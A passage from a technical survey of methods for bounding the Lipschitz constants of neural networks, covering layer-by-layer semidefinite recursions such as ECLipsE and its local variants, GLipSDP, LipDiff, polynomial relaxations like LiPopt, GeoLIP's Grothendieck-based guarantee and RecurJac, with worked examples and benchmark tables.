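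Splitting the matrix this way adds many unknowns. In the example with 24 hidden layers of 60 neurons, no piece has more than 120 rows, but each of the 23 overlaps adds a symmetric 60-by-60 matrix with 1,830 free entries. Together, the overlaps add about 42,000 unknowns to the 1,440 multipliers. With layers of 1,000 neurons, a single overlap adds about half a million.

Chordal-LipSDP also has a parameter $\tau$ that couples nearby neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani point out in *ECLipsE* (2024) that only $\tau = 0$ gives a valid bound. The other settings rely on the false inequality behind LipSDP-Network.

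### Passing one matrix from layer to layer

One can also eliminate the layers one after another, starting at the input. Let $\Delta a_k$ be the output difference of hidden layer $k$, with $\Delta a_0 = \Delta x$. Suppose that a positive definite matrix $M_{k-1}$ is known for which

$$\Delta a_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1}\,\Delta a_{k-1} \le \|\Delta x\|^2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. At the start this is true with $M_0 = I$. The slope constraints of layer $k$, for slopes between 0 and 1, say that $2\Delta a_k^\top T_k(W^{k-1}\Delta a_{k-1} - \Delta a_k)$ is at least 0. Subtracting this quantity from the left-hand side keeps the inequality true:

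$$\Delta a_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1}\Delta a_{k-1} - 2\Delta a_k^\top T_kW^{k-1}\Delta a_{k-1} + 2\Delta a_k^\top T_k\Delta a_k \le \|\Delta x\|^2.$$

Completing the square in $\Delta a_{k-1}$ gives the smallest value that the left-hand side can take for a given $\Delta a_k$. This value is $\Delta a_k^\top M_k\Delta a_k$ with

$$M_k = 2T_k - T_kF_kT_k, \qquad F_k = W^{k-1}M_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}.$$

The inequality therefore also holds for the next layer, and we only need to carry forward $M_k$, which has one row per neuron in that layer. After the last hidden layer, the best bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $F_{\ell+1} = W^\ell M_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell\top}$.

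Xu and Sivaranjani prove that this recursion is an exact restatement of LipSDP. Multipliers satisfy the large LMI exactly when every $M_k$ is positive definite and the last step gives a squared bound below $\rho$. The multipliers here are LipSDP's divided by $\rho$. The recursion does not specify how to choose them.

$M_k$ describes an ellipsoid that contains every output difference layer $k$ can produce when the inputs differ by at most 1. Many ellipsoids contain all these differences, and one that is narrow in one direction may have to be long in another. The best choice depends on which directions the later layers respond to.

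### Choosing the multipliers greedily

ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers by looking only one weight matrix ahead. At layer $k$ it looks for the multipliers that make the largest eigenvalue of $F_{k+1}$ as small as possible. This means finding the largest number $c$ with

$$2T_k - T_kF_kT_k \succeq c\,W^{k\top}W^k.$$

A Schur complement turns the condition into a small LMI. The algorithm then fixes the multipliers and does not revise them. Bounding the ellipsoid's longest axis is a sensible objective, but later layers may be nearly insensitive to that direction.

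A network with one input shows the loss. Its first hidden layer computes $a_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $a_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, and its output is

$$0.1\,\mathrm{relu}(a_1 + a_2) + \mathrm{relu}(a_1 - a_2).$$

By symmetry both first-layer neurons get the same multiplier $t$. Then $F_2$ is diagonal, with entries $1/(t(1-t))$ for the sum and $1/t$ for the difference. ECLipsE minimises the larger entry, which belongs to the sum, and picks $t = 0.5$. The entries are then 4 and 2. But the output depends mainly on the difference, for which a $t$ close to 1 would be better. LipSDP weighs both, picks $t \approx 0.91$ and gets a bound very close to the true constant:

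| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| norm product | 2.01 |
| ECLipsE-Fast (closed form, below) | 1.65 |
| ECLipsE | 1.43 |
| LipSDP | 1.105 |
| true constant | 1.1 |

With a single hidden layer, ECLipsE's bound is as tight as LipSDP's, because the next weight matrix is also the last one. Xu and Sivaranjani call the loss of tightness in deeper networks unavoidable but minor, though their later results suggest that it grows with depth. On random networks with 60 neurons per layer, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports ECLipsE bounds that are 1.2 times the LipSDP optimum for 5 layers, 4.3 times for 25, and 45 times for 70.

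The number of operations ECLipsE needs grows only linearly with depth. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani put it on the order of $nm^4$, compared with $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP. ECLipsE is still slow for wide networks. With 50 layers, it exceeded their 30-minute limit when the layers reached 300 neurons.

### Closed-form multipliers

ECLipsE-Fast does not need a solver. It gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier $t$ and does not use the next weight matrix. If $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F_k$, the smallest eigenvalue of $M_k = 2tI - t^2F_k$ is $2t - t^2\sigma$. This is largest at $t = 1/\sigma$, where it equals $1/\sigma$.

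The ECLipsE-Fast bound is never larger than the norm product. Since $M_k \succeq I/\sigma$, the largest eigenvalue of $F_{k+1}$ is at most $\sigma\|W^k\|^2$, so each layer multiplies the bound by at most the norm of its weight matrix. For $f_a(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, ECLipsE-Fast gives $\sqrt2$, while the norm product is 2 and LipSDP gives the exact value, 1.

The computation now takes on the order of $nm^3$ operations. Xu and Sivaranjani bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 15.6 seconds. On digit classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast, ECLipsE and both valid versions of LipSDP gave very similar bounds, so Xu and Sivaranjani recommend the closed-form method, ECLipsE-Fast, for shallow networks.

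Like LipSDP-Layer, ECLipsE-Fast is sensitive to the scaling of neurons. Its bound for $f_a$ rises from 1.41 to 7.14 when the network is rescaled to have incoming weights $(10, 1)$ and outgoing weights $(0.1, -1)$.

In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) derive a family of closed-form bounds that includes ECLipsE-Fast as a special case. Any multipliers that satisfy the LMI give a valid bound, so one can evaluate several choices and keep the smallest bound.

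One way to give each neuron its own multiplier without a solver is to pick positive numbers $q_i$ and set

$$t_i = \Big(\sum_j |F_{ij}|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $F_{ij}$ are the entries of $F_k$. The matrix $T_k^{-1} - F_k$ is then positive semidefinite, so $M_k \succeq T_k$, and the recursion can continue. For the rescaled $f_a$, equal $q_i$ give a bound of 2.46. The choice $q_i = 1/\sqrt{F_{ii}}$ compensates for the rescaling and gives 1.41 again. It still doesn't reach LipSDP's value of 1, because it takes no account of the outgoing weights.

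### Convolutional layers

GLipSDP, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer's method for general architectures, also passes a matrix from layer to layer. It attaches a squared length $\Delta^\top X_k\Delta$ to each layer, where $X_k$ plays the same role as $M_k$ up to a factor $\rho$. Unlike ECLipsE, GLipSDP leaves all the $X_k$ unknown and optimises them together. In control theory this is dynamic programming, with each layer as one time step and $X_k$ summarising everything before it.

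GLipSDP reaches the LipSDP optimum for fully connected networks. On all 20 small networks tested in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, the two methods gave the same Lipschitz bounds to every printed digit. GLipSDP's running time grew roughly in proportion to depth but steeply with width. On 25-layer networks, it took 50 seconds with 40 neurons per layer and 339 seconds with 60.

The approach is most useful for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. A layer with 32 channels on a 28-by-28 image has 25,088 outputs, so $X_k$ would need 25,088 rows if the layer were written as an ordinary weight matrix. Pauli and colleagues instead treat the layer as a dynamical system that moves across the image and stores the last few pixels.

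A filter on a one-dimensional signal shows how this works. Let the output at position $t$ be $y_t = u_t + u_{t-1}$, and let the state $s_t = u_{t-1}$ store the previous entry. Suppose that a number $P \ge 0$ satisfies

$$P\,u_t^2 - P\,s_t^2 + y_t^2 \le \gamma^2u_t^2$$

for all $u_t$ and $s_t$. Now add this inequality over all positions. Since $s_{t+1} = u_t$, the terms with $P$ cancel between neighbours, and the sum of the $y_t^2$ is at most $\gamma^2$ times the sum of the $u_t^2$. The condition is an LMI for a 2-by-2 matrix, however long the signal is. Its best solution is $P = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$.

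The result has to hold for signals of every length, which makes it slightly loose for short ones. The exact constant is 1.618 for a signal with two entries and 1.997 for one with 28. In a whole network, the squared length between two convolutional layers must also have the same form at every pixel.

### Turning the program into an eigenvalue problem

LipDiff, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), keeps the large matrix but removes the LMI. Let $\mu$ be the largest eigenvalue of LipSDP's matrix for some $\rho$ and $T$, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. LipSDP requires $\mu = 0$, while LipDiff allows a positive $\mu$ and adds a penalty to the bound.

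The reason why a penalty is enough is that the hidden differences cannot be arbitrarily large. Stack $\Delta x$ and all hidden output differences into one vector $\xi$. By the norm-product argument, $\|\xi\|^2 \le C\|\Delta x\|^2$ with

$$C = 1 + \|W^0\|^2 + \|W^1\|^2\|W^0\|^2 + \dots,$$

where the last term includes every weight matrix except $W^\ell$. The slope constraints then give

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + \mu\,\|\xi\|^2 \le (\rho + C\mu)\,\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

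This holds for any nonnegative $\rho$ and multipliers, so one can minimise $\rho + C\mu$ by gradient descent in standard deep learning software. Computing the largest eigenvalue requires only matrix-vector products, so one never has to store the full matrix. Wang and colleagues applied the method to networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Standard solvers cannot handle networks nearly this large.

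The weak point is the size of $C$. A network with 60 layers and a norm product of $3.3 \times 10^{10}$ has $C > 10^{20}$ if no weight norm exceeds 2.5. Stopping with an eigenvalue of only $10^{-6}$ would then add more than $10^{14}$ to the squared bound. This may explain why, in Xu and Sivaranjani's comparisons, LipDiff returned values far above the norm product on deep random networks, even though it was the only method they ran on a data-centre GPU. They call such values invalid. The values may well be correct bounds, but they are useless because the norm product is already a tighter one.

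### Adding local information to the recursion

Xu and Sivaranjani then extended ECLipsE to local bounds in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which appeared in October 2025 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Semidefinite local bounds were not new, since Local-LipSDP had already used slope ranges for a region of inputs in 2020. Xu and Sivaranjani write in their introduction that earlier work on scalable semidefinite bounds was limited to global constants, which may be fair for the fast methods they list. Their new contribution is to compute the slope ranges in the same recursion as the Lipschitz bound, with computation that grows linearly with depth.

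The region is a ball with centre $x_c$ and radius $r$. At each layer, the algorithm already has $M_{k-1}$ from the previous one. A neuron with incoming weights $w$ (as a row) has the pre-activation difference $w\,\Delta a_{k-1}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(w\,\Delta a_{k-1})^2 \le \big(w M_{k-1}^{-1}w^\top\big)\big(\Delta a_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1}\Delta a_{k-1}\big) \le w M_{k-1}^{-1}w^\top\,\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

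So $L_i = \sqrt{w M_{k-1}^{-1}w^\top}$ is a Lipschitz bound for this one neuron. These numbers are the square roots of the diagonal of $F_k$, which the recursion needs anyway. Running the network once at $x_c$ gives the neuron's pre-activation there, $z_i$, and its range over the ball is

$$[\,z_i - rL_i,\; z_i + rL_i\,].$$

The algorithm finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function over this range, uses them to choose the layer's multipliers, and computes $M_k$. The first layer's constants are the norms of its weight rows, which don't depend on the slopes, so every later range is computed from bounds already proved.

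General slope bounds change the recursion slightly. With $D_\alpha$ and $D_\beta$ the diagonal matrices of lower and upper slopes in layer $k$, it becomes

$$X_k = M_{k-1} + 2\,W^{(k-1)\top}D_\alpha T_kD_\beta W^{k-1},$$

$$M_k = 2T_k - T_k(D_\alpha + D_\beta)\,W^{k-1}X_k^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}(D_\alpha + D_\beta)\,T_k.$$

This $X_k$ is not the matrix of the same name in GLipSDP. For slopes between 0 and 1, the second term of $X_k$ vanishes and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

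In the network from the table of bounds above, both first-layer constants are 1. On the ball with centre 0.5 and radius 0.2, the pre-activations therefore lie in $[0.3, 0.7]$ and $[-0.7, -0.3]$, which fixes the slopes at 1 and 0. The sum and the difference then both equal $x$, which is positive, so the remaining slopes are also 1. The bound is 1.1, which is the exact value.

With radius 0.6, both first-layer ranges contain zero. The constants for the second layer become 2 and $\sqrt2$, and those ranges contain zero too. The bound returns to ECLipsE's 1.43.

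### The three variants and their safeguards

The variants differ in how they choose the multipliers. Acc uses a separate multiplier for each neuron and solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, as ECLipsE does. Fast uses one multiplier per layer, which leaves two unknowns in each program. CF uses a closed form like ECLipsE-Fast's.

CF's closed form requires the second term of $X_k$ to be zero, so CF widens each slope range until one end is zero. For example, $[0.9, 1]$ becomes $[0, 1]$. This can discard most of the information in the local ranges, especially for a ReLU known to be active.

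If all neurons in a layer have a fixed slope, the layer is linear and the algorithm merges it with the next one. If only some do, the multipliers of those neurons can grow without limit. Acc then solves the program only for the neurons without a fixed slope and gives each fixed-slope neuron a large finite multiplier, 100 times the average in the experiments. It also checks the solver's answer and uses Fast or CF for that layer if the answer violates the LMI. The bound remains valid because any multipliers that keep the matrices positive definite are allowed.

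### Slopes of both signs: SiLU and GELU

The theorem that guarantees a solution at every layer assumes that the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's slope never have opposite signs. Under this assumption, $X_k \succeq M_{k-1}$, so $X_k$ is positive definite for any multipliers. ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and ELU meet the condition because they never decrease.

SiLU and GELU violate the condition globally, although *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* calls it very mild and lists SiLU among the functions that ECLipsE could not handle. SiLU decreases until about $-1.28$ and then increases, and GELU does the same at about $-0.75$. A neuron meets the condition only if its pre-activation range lies entirely on one side of this turning point, which is likely for most neurons in a small region but unlikely in a large one.

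The condition is stronger than necessary for Acc and Fast. Very small multipliers keep both $X_k$ and $M_k$ positive definite whatever the signs are, so a solution always exists. CF does require the condition, so the final fallback is unavailable for activation functions that violate it.

A simple substitute is to treat such a layer as in the norm product. If $\gamma$ is the largest absolute slope in the layer and $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F_k$, then $M_k = I/(\gamma^2\sigma)$ is always valid. For GELU, $\gamma$ is at most 1.13. The tests cover only ReLU, leaky ReLU and ELU, so it is still unknown how well the method works for SiLU and GELU.

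### Time and tightness on random networks

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares the methods on random networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs, on a ball of radius 1. Each weight matrix has a norm between 0.8 and 2.5. Xu and Sivaranjani ran all the methods themselves, including the competing ones. They ran all except LipDiff on a laptop with 12 cores and 16 GB of memory.

The table shows two of the 40 networks, both with 60 neurons per layer. The 25-layer network uses ReLU and the 60-layer network uses ELU. Each ratio is the bound divided by the norm product. For the 60-layer network, LipSDP ran on pieces of ten layers, three at a time.

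| Method | 25 layers: time | 25 layers: ratio | 60 layers: time | 60 layers: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 417 s | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ | 728 s | $7.4\times10^{-10}$ |
| LipSDP-Layer | 186 s | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ | 73 s | $1.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| GLipSDP | 339 s | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ | 570 s | $1.0\times10^{-10}$ |
| LipDiff (GPU) | 145 s | 0.88 | 1,258 s | $2.6\times10^{6}$ |
| ECLipsE | 44 s | $3.2\times10^{-4}$ | 221 s | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ |
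| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.05 s | $2.5\times10^{-3}$ | 0.13 s | $4.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Local, Acc | 36 s | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 285 s | $1.7\times10^{-9}$ |
| Local, Fast | 34 s | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ | 157 s | $2.5\times10^{-9}$ |
| Local, CF | 0.31 s | $1.9\times10^{-3}$ | 0.84 s | $4.4\times10^{-7}$ |

The ratios are tiny mainly because the norm product is so loose for deep random networks, where it multiplies dozens of overestimates together. On the trained three-layer digit classifier that Kuang and colleagues tested, ECLipsE was only a third below the norm product.

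On the network with 25 layers, local information lowers the bound by a factor of several thousand. On the network with 60 layers, the local bound from Acc is 16 times looser than the global bound from GLipSDP, because the greedy choice of multipliers loosens the bound more than the narrower slope ranges tighten it.

There are other such cases. In the results of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Acc gave looser bounds than LipSDP-Neuron on 11 of the 20 small networks (those with up to 25 layers), by up to a factor of 5.5, although the paper describes Acc as equal or better on these networks. Acc was also looser than ECLipsE, which uses no local information, on three of the networks. The theorem that narrower slope ranges never loosen the bound applies to the optimum of the full program, which a greedy method does not reach.

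On the 20 larger networks, which had 30 to 70 layers, the Acc bound was below 0.01 in 12 cases and between 55 and 37,000 in the other 8. Its largest improvement over LipSDP-Neuron run in pieces was a factor of about 13 trillion, for 70 layers of 60 neurons. On 5 of the 20 networks, however, Acc was looser than LipSDP-Neuron, even though LipSDP-Neuron was run in pieces.

The printed values show that ECLipsE-Fast and CF give looser bounds than LipSDP-Layer applied in pieces, although the discussion of these networks also states the opposite. For 60 layers of 100 neurons, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is 25 times the LipSDP-Layer bound. The advantage of the closed forms is speed. CF took 3.4 seconds even for 70 layers of 120 neurons.

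To get one reliable bound, a user can compute several of these and take the smallest, since a global bound also holds locally. For the 60-layer network, the smallest would be GLipSDP's.

### Shrinking the region

A second experiment explains the two groups. Xu and Sivaranjani took three random leaky ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer and shrank the ball around a fixed point. They compared the bounds with the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is a lower bound on the true local constant. The results for Acc are:

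| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | $1.8\times10^{6}$ | $1.7\times10^{14}$ |
| 1 | 9.2 | $9.4\times10^{5}$ | $1.4\times10^{14}$ |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | $8.5\times10^{4}$ | $9.3\times10^{11}$ |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ |
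| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ |

For the smallest ball, the bound equals the Jacobian norm to the printed precision, so it is essentially exact. For the deep networks, the bound drops suddenly at intermediate radii. With 30 layers, it falls by a factor of more than nine million between radius 1/5 and 1/25.

The drop occurs because the recursion uses the results from earlier layers to compute the constants for later ones. Having many undecided neurons in the early layers makes the next layer's constants large, which widens the ranges and leaves even more neurons undecided. If the early layers are mostly decided, the constants stay close to the true ones and the ranges stay narrow, so the later layers are decided too. A small change in the radius can switch a deep network between these two cases.

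It is unclear how loose the bounds are at larger radii. The Jacobian may be much smaller at the centre than elsewhere in the ball, so the ratio of $6\times10^{8}$ for 30 layers and radius 1 could reflect both real variation in the Jacobian and looseness in the bound. Sampling the Jacobian at many points in the ball would have given a better estimate of the looseness.

For 30 layers, the bound rises slightly when the radius shrinks from 1/125 to 1/625. The true Lipschitz constant cannot rise, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. The greedy method again causes the increase, and using the smaller of the two bounds for the smaller ball avoids it.

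CF's bounds were never close to the Jacobian norm. At the smallest radius, they were still 10.3 for 5 layers and $6\times10^{5}$ for 30 layers. This is probably because CF widens the slope ranges. If even one neuron in a layer is undecided, CF allows every active neuron in that layer any slope between 0 and 1.

### Normally and robustly trained digit classifiers

The third experiment uses trained networks. Both have three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons and classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with at least 98% accuracy. One had ordinary training. The training of the other included a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, which is meant to make the network more robust. Xu and Sivaranjani computed local bounds with Fast around 20 images and attacked both networks with perturbations of the same sizes:

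| Radius | Bounds, normal training | Bounds, robust training | Failures, normal | Failures, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/16 | 69.2 to 74.4 | 54.7 to 56.6 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/64 | 37.4 to 44.7 | 31.4 to 41.0 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 14.6 to 21.1 | 5.5 to 9.7 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The robustly trained network has smaller Lipschitz bounds and fewer failures at every radius. With only two networks, this is weak evidence that smaller bounds indicate greater robustness. At the small radii, the failure rates are also close to the 2% error rate that a network with 98% accuracy has without any attack.

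Local information clearly improves the bounds only at radii of about 1/32 and below. At radius 1/2, all 20 images have the same bound to at least six digits, so the bound is effectively global. A perturbation of length 1/32, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.3 grey levels out of 255.

For the robust network, Xu and Sivaranjani also computed certified radii, taking the best result over all region sizes for each image. The radii averaged 0.0122, 6.1 times the average from the norm product of 236. Most of this gain does not come from locality, because the bound of 60 at radius 1/2 already improves on the norm product by a factor of 3.9, and restricting the region adds a factor of about 1.6.

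A certified radius of 0.0122 allows a single pixel to change by three grey levels. The attacks at radius 1/2, about 40 times as large, succeeded on fewer than 5% of images. Failed attacks don't prove that an image is safe at that radius, but they suggest that the true safe radii are often much larger than the certified ones.

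## Linear, polynomial and bound-propagation alternatives

LipSDP gives Euclidean bounds, but robustness tests on images often allow a small change to every pixel, which is measured in the maximum norm $\ell_\infty$. The methods in this section bound the norm of the Jacobian over the region, usually directly in $\ell_\infty$, which avoids the loss from converting a Euclidean bound. For a network with one output, the $\ell_\infty$ methods bound the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gradient is computed from the weight matrices and the neurons' slopes by the chain rule.

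Most of these methods let each slope vary independently over its range. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) defines the formal Lipschitz constant as the largest gradient norm under this assumption. The gradient of $f_a$ is $s_1 - s_2$, so its formal constant is 1. The gradient of $f_b$ is $s_1 + s_2$, so its formal constant is 2, although its true constant is 1. A relaxation that treats the slopes as independent cannot give a bound below the formal constant.

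### Polynomials and linear programs

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduced LiPopt, which treats the formal constant as the maximum of a polynomial. The sum of the absolute entries of $\nabla f$ is the largest value of $t^\top \nabla f$ over vectors $t$ with entries between $-1$ and 1. The product $t^\top \nabla f$ is a polynomial $p$ in the entries of $t$ and the slopes, all of which can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

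A number $\lambda$ is an upper bound if $\lambda - p$ is never negative on that box. LiPopt proves this by writing $\lambda - p$ as a sum of products of the factors $x_j$ and $1 - x_j$ with nonnegative weights, since such products cannot be negative on the box. For $f_a$, with $t = 2s_0 - 1$, the polynomial is $(2s_0 - 1)(s_1 - s_2)$, and

$$1 - p = s_0(1 - s_1) + (1 - s_0)(1 - s_2) + s_1(1 - s_0) + s_0 s_2.$$

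This identity proves an upper bound of 1. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear constraints on $\lambda$ and the weights, so finding the smallest $\lambda$ is a linear program.

Raising the limit on the number of factors in each product gives a hierarchy of linear programs whose bounds never increase and converge to the formal constant. The limit must be at least the degree of $p$, which equals the number of weight matrices. For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, raising the limit from two to three increases the number of products from about 1.6 million to more than 900 million.

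LiPopt needs far fewer products for sparse networks, because it groups each neuron of the last hidden layer with the inputs and neurons that have a path to it, and uses only products within a group. Each group covers a small patch of the image in a convolutional network, but contains almost all the inputs and neurons in a fully connected one.

Latorre and colleagues tested a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, after removing 95% of its weights. For one output, sampling gave a lower bound of 84.2 on the Lipschitz constant. LiPopt gave upper bounds of 94.6 with three factors and 88.3 with four, so the four-factor bound is at most 5% too high. A semidefinite relaxation of the same polynomial gave 98.8, and the norm product in $\ell_\infty$ gave 691.5.

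LiPopt becomes a local method when narrower slope ranges replace the range from 0 to 1. Its underlying theorem assumes a differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU.

### Tying the slopes to the input

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, extended the approach to ReLU and added the link between a neuron's slope $v$ and its pre-activation $z$:

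$$v(v - 1) = 0, \qquad (v - \tfrac12)\,z \ge 0.$$

The first condition restricts $v$ to 0 or 1, and the second determines which, unless $z = 0$. Similar constraints describe the neuron's output, so the problem includes the biases and the input region.

The network $\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x - 0.1)$ shows the benefit. Its derivative is $v_1 + v_2$, and its formal constant is 2. Multiply both neurons' second condition by $v_1v_2$, which is never negative. Since $v_1^2 = v_1$ and $v_2^2 = v_2$, the results simplify to

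$$\tfrac12 v_1v_2\,(x - 0.1) \ge 0, \qquad \tfrac12 v_1v_2\,(-x - 0.1) \ge 0.$$

Adding them gives $-0.1\,v_1v_2 \ge 0$, so $v_1v_2 = 0$ and at most one neuron is active. The bound is therefore 1, the true Lipschitz constant. For $f_b$ the same steps give only $0 \ge 0$, so the bound stays at 2, the same value LipMIP gives.

Lasserre's hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger semidefinite programs, searches for such derivations automatically. For 784 inputs, even a sparse version of its second level would need matrices with about 309,000 rows, so Chen and colleagues use a smaller heuristic version. On a random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons at the densest setting, the heuristic gave a global bound of 2.68 in 10 seconds. LiPopt with three factors gave 4.68 in 71 seconds, and sampling gave a lower bound of 1.86. With a second hidden layer, the heuristic still gave a tighter bound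 than LiPopt with three factors, 2.05 against 3.57, but it took 174 seconds and LiPopt took 6.

LipLP, the linear relaxation of Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP, keeps a weaker link between slopes and inputs. For the same example on the interval $[-r, r]$, with $r > 0.1$, it returns $2r/(r + 0.1)$, which is 1.09 for $r = 0.12$, 1.33 for $r = 0.2$ and 1.98 for $r = 10$. The true constant is always 1, so LipLP is nearly exact at $r = 0.12$ and nearly as loose as the formal constant at $r = 10$.

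### GeoLIP and its approximation guarantee

GeoLIP, the method of Wang and colleagues, comes with a limit on how far it can exceed the formal constant of a network with one hidden layer. The gradient of such a network is $Ay$, where $A = W^{0\top}\mathrm{diag}(W^1)$ and $y$ contains the slopes. For slopes between 0 and 1, the maximum occurs with every slope at 0 or 1. Substituting $y_j = (1 + z_j)/2$ turns the problem into

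$$\max \; \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, t_i\,(z_0 + z_j), \qquad t_i,\, z_0,\, z_j \in \{-1, 1\}.$$

Adding the sign $z_0$ does not change the maximum, because flipping all signs at once leaves the objective unchanged. Apart from the factor $\tfrac12$, this is the known problem of computing a matrix's $\infty \to 1$ mixed norm, which is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the entries of a matrix–vector product when the vector's entries are all $\pm1$.

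GeoLIP replaces every sign with a unit vector and every product of signs with an inner product, which gives a semidefinite program. The program's value is at least the formal constant, because signs are one-dimensional unit vectors. Grothendieck proved in 1956 that this relaxation increases the value by at most a fixed factor, whatever the size of the matrix. The smallest such factor is unknown, but it is below 1.783.

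Krivine's proof of this number rounds the vectors back to signs. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the optimal unit vectors and $c = \ln(1 + \sqrt2) \approx 0.881$. One can construct new unit vectors $u_i'$ and $v_j'$ whose inner products are $\sin(c\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle)$. Now draw a random plane through the origin and give each new vector the sign $+1$ or $-1$ according to its side. Two vectors at angle $\theta$ get different signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the expected product of their signs is

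$$1 - \frac{2\theta}{\pi} = \frac2\pi \arcsin\langle u_i', v_j'\rangle = \frac{2c}{\pi}\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle \approx 0.561\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle.$$

The proof needs the new vectors so that the sine cancels the arcsine. Every term then shrinks by the same factor, so the expected total is 0.561 times the value of the semidefinite program. Some choice of signs must do at least as well as this average, so the program's value is at most $1/0.561$, or about 1.78, times the best total that any choice of signs achieves.

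The relaxation loses accuracy on simple networks. The function $f_a(x_1 + x_2) + f_a(x_1 - x_2)$ has two inputs and four ReLUs. Its formal and true $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constants are both 2, but GeoLIP gives $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$.

The guarantee is consistent with Jordan and Dimakis's result that no fast algorithm can approximate the true $\ell_\infty$ constant well. Their proof relies on biases that prevent certain neurons from being active together, whereas the guarantee applies to the formal constant, which ignores biases. GeoLIP's bound can therefore be much more than 1.783 times the true constant.

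Wang and colleagues use the same analysis to prove a new guarantee for LipSDP. For one hidden layer, they show that LipSDP is the dual of the corresponding Euclidean relaxation and has the same value. Its bound is therefore at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ times the formal Euclidean constant, or about 25% above it. They cite a proof that approximating the underlying matrix problem within any smaller factor is NP-hard.

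### A semidefinite program for the maximum norm

For deeper networks, GeoLIP adapts LipSDP's matrix inequality. LipSDP compares the squared output change with $\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$. One can instead give every input its own multiplier $\tau_j \ge 0$ and use the same slope constraints to prove

$$|\Delta y|^2 \le \sum_j \tau_j\,\Delta x_j^2 \le \Big(\sum_j \tau_j\Big)\,\|\Delta x\|_\infty^2.$$

Minimising the sum of the $\tau_j$ gives an $\ell_\infty$ bound without conversion. For a function that returns one of 784 pixels, the program sets that pixel's multiplier to 1 and the others to 0, so the bound is 1, whereas conversion gives 28.

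Wang and colleagues computed global constants for one output of fully connected digit classifiers:

| Hidden layers | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | LiPopt, two factors | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 neurons | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 1 of 256 neurons | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |
| 7 of 64 neurons | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | too slow | $8.2\times10^7$ |

For the smallest network, checking all $2^{16}$ activation patterns took 4.8 seconds and gave a formal constant of 175.24. The sampled lower bound is the same, so this is also the true constant, and GeoLIP's bound is 5.7% too high. GeoLIP took between 22 and 28 seconds, depending on the formulation, and LiPopt took 26 minutes. LiPopt with three factors would have needed at least 200 hours on a network with only 8 hidden neurons, so its good results on the pruned classifier depended on sparsity.

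### Bounding each entry of the Jacobian

FastLip and RecurJac compute lower and upper bounds on every entry of the Jacobian by working through the layers with simple arithmetic, without solving an optimisation problem. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, describe FastLip as a layer-by-layer method for ReLU networks that quickly becomes less effective as depth grows.

RecurJac improves on it by using the signs of gradient entries. Suppose the chain rule multiplies a gradient entry $v$ by an undecided neuron's slope $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, and then by a weight $w$. If $v$ is never negative on the region, $svw$ is largest at $s = 1$ when $w$ is positive and at $s = 0$ when $w$ is negative. The slope is then fixed in the bound, so RecurJac can merge two weight matrices and continue with a shallower network. If the sign of $v$ is unknown, RecurJac uses the endpoints of $v$'s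 interval instead.

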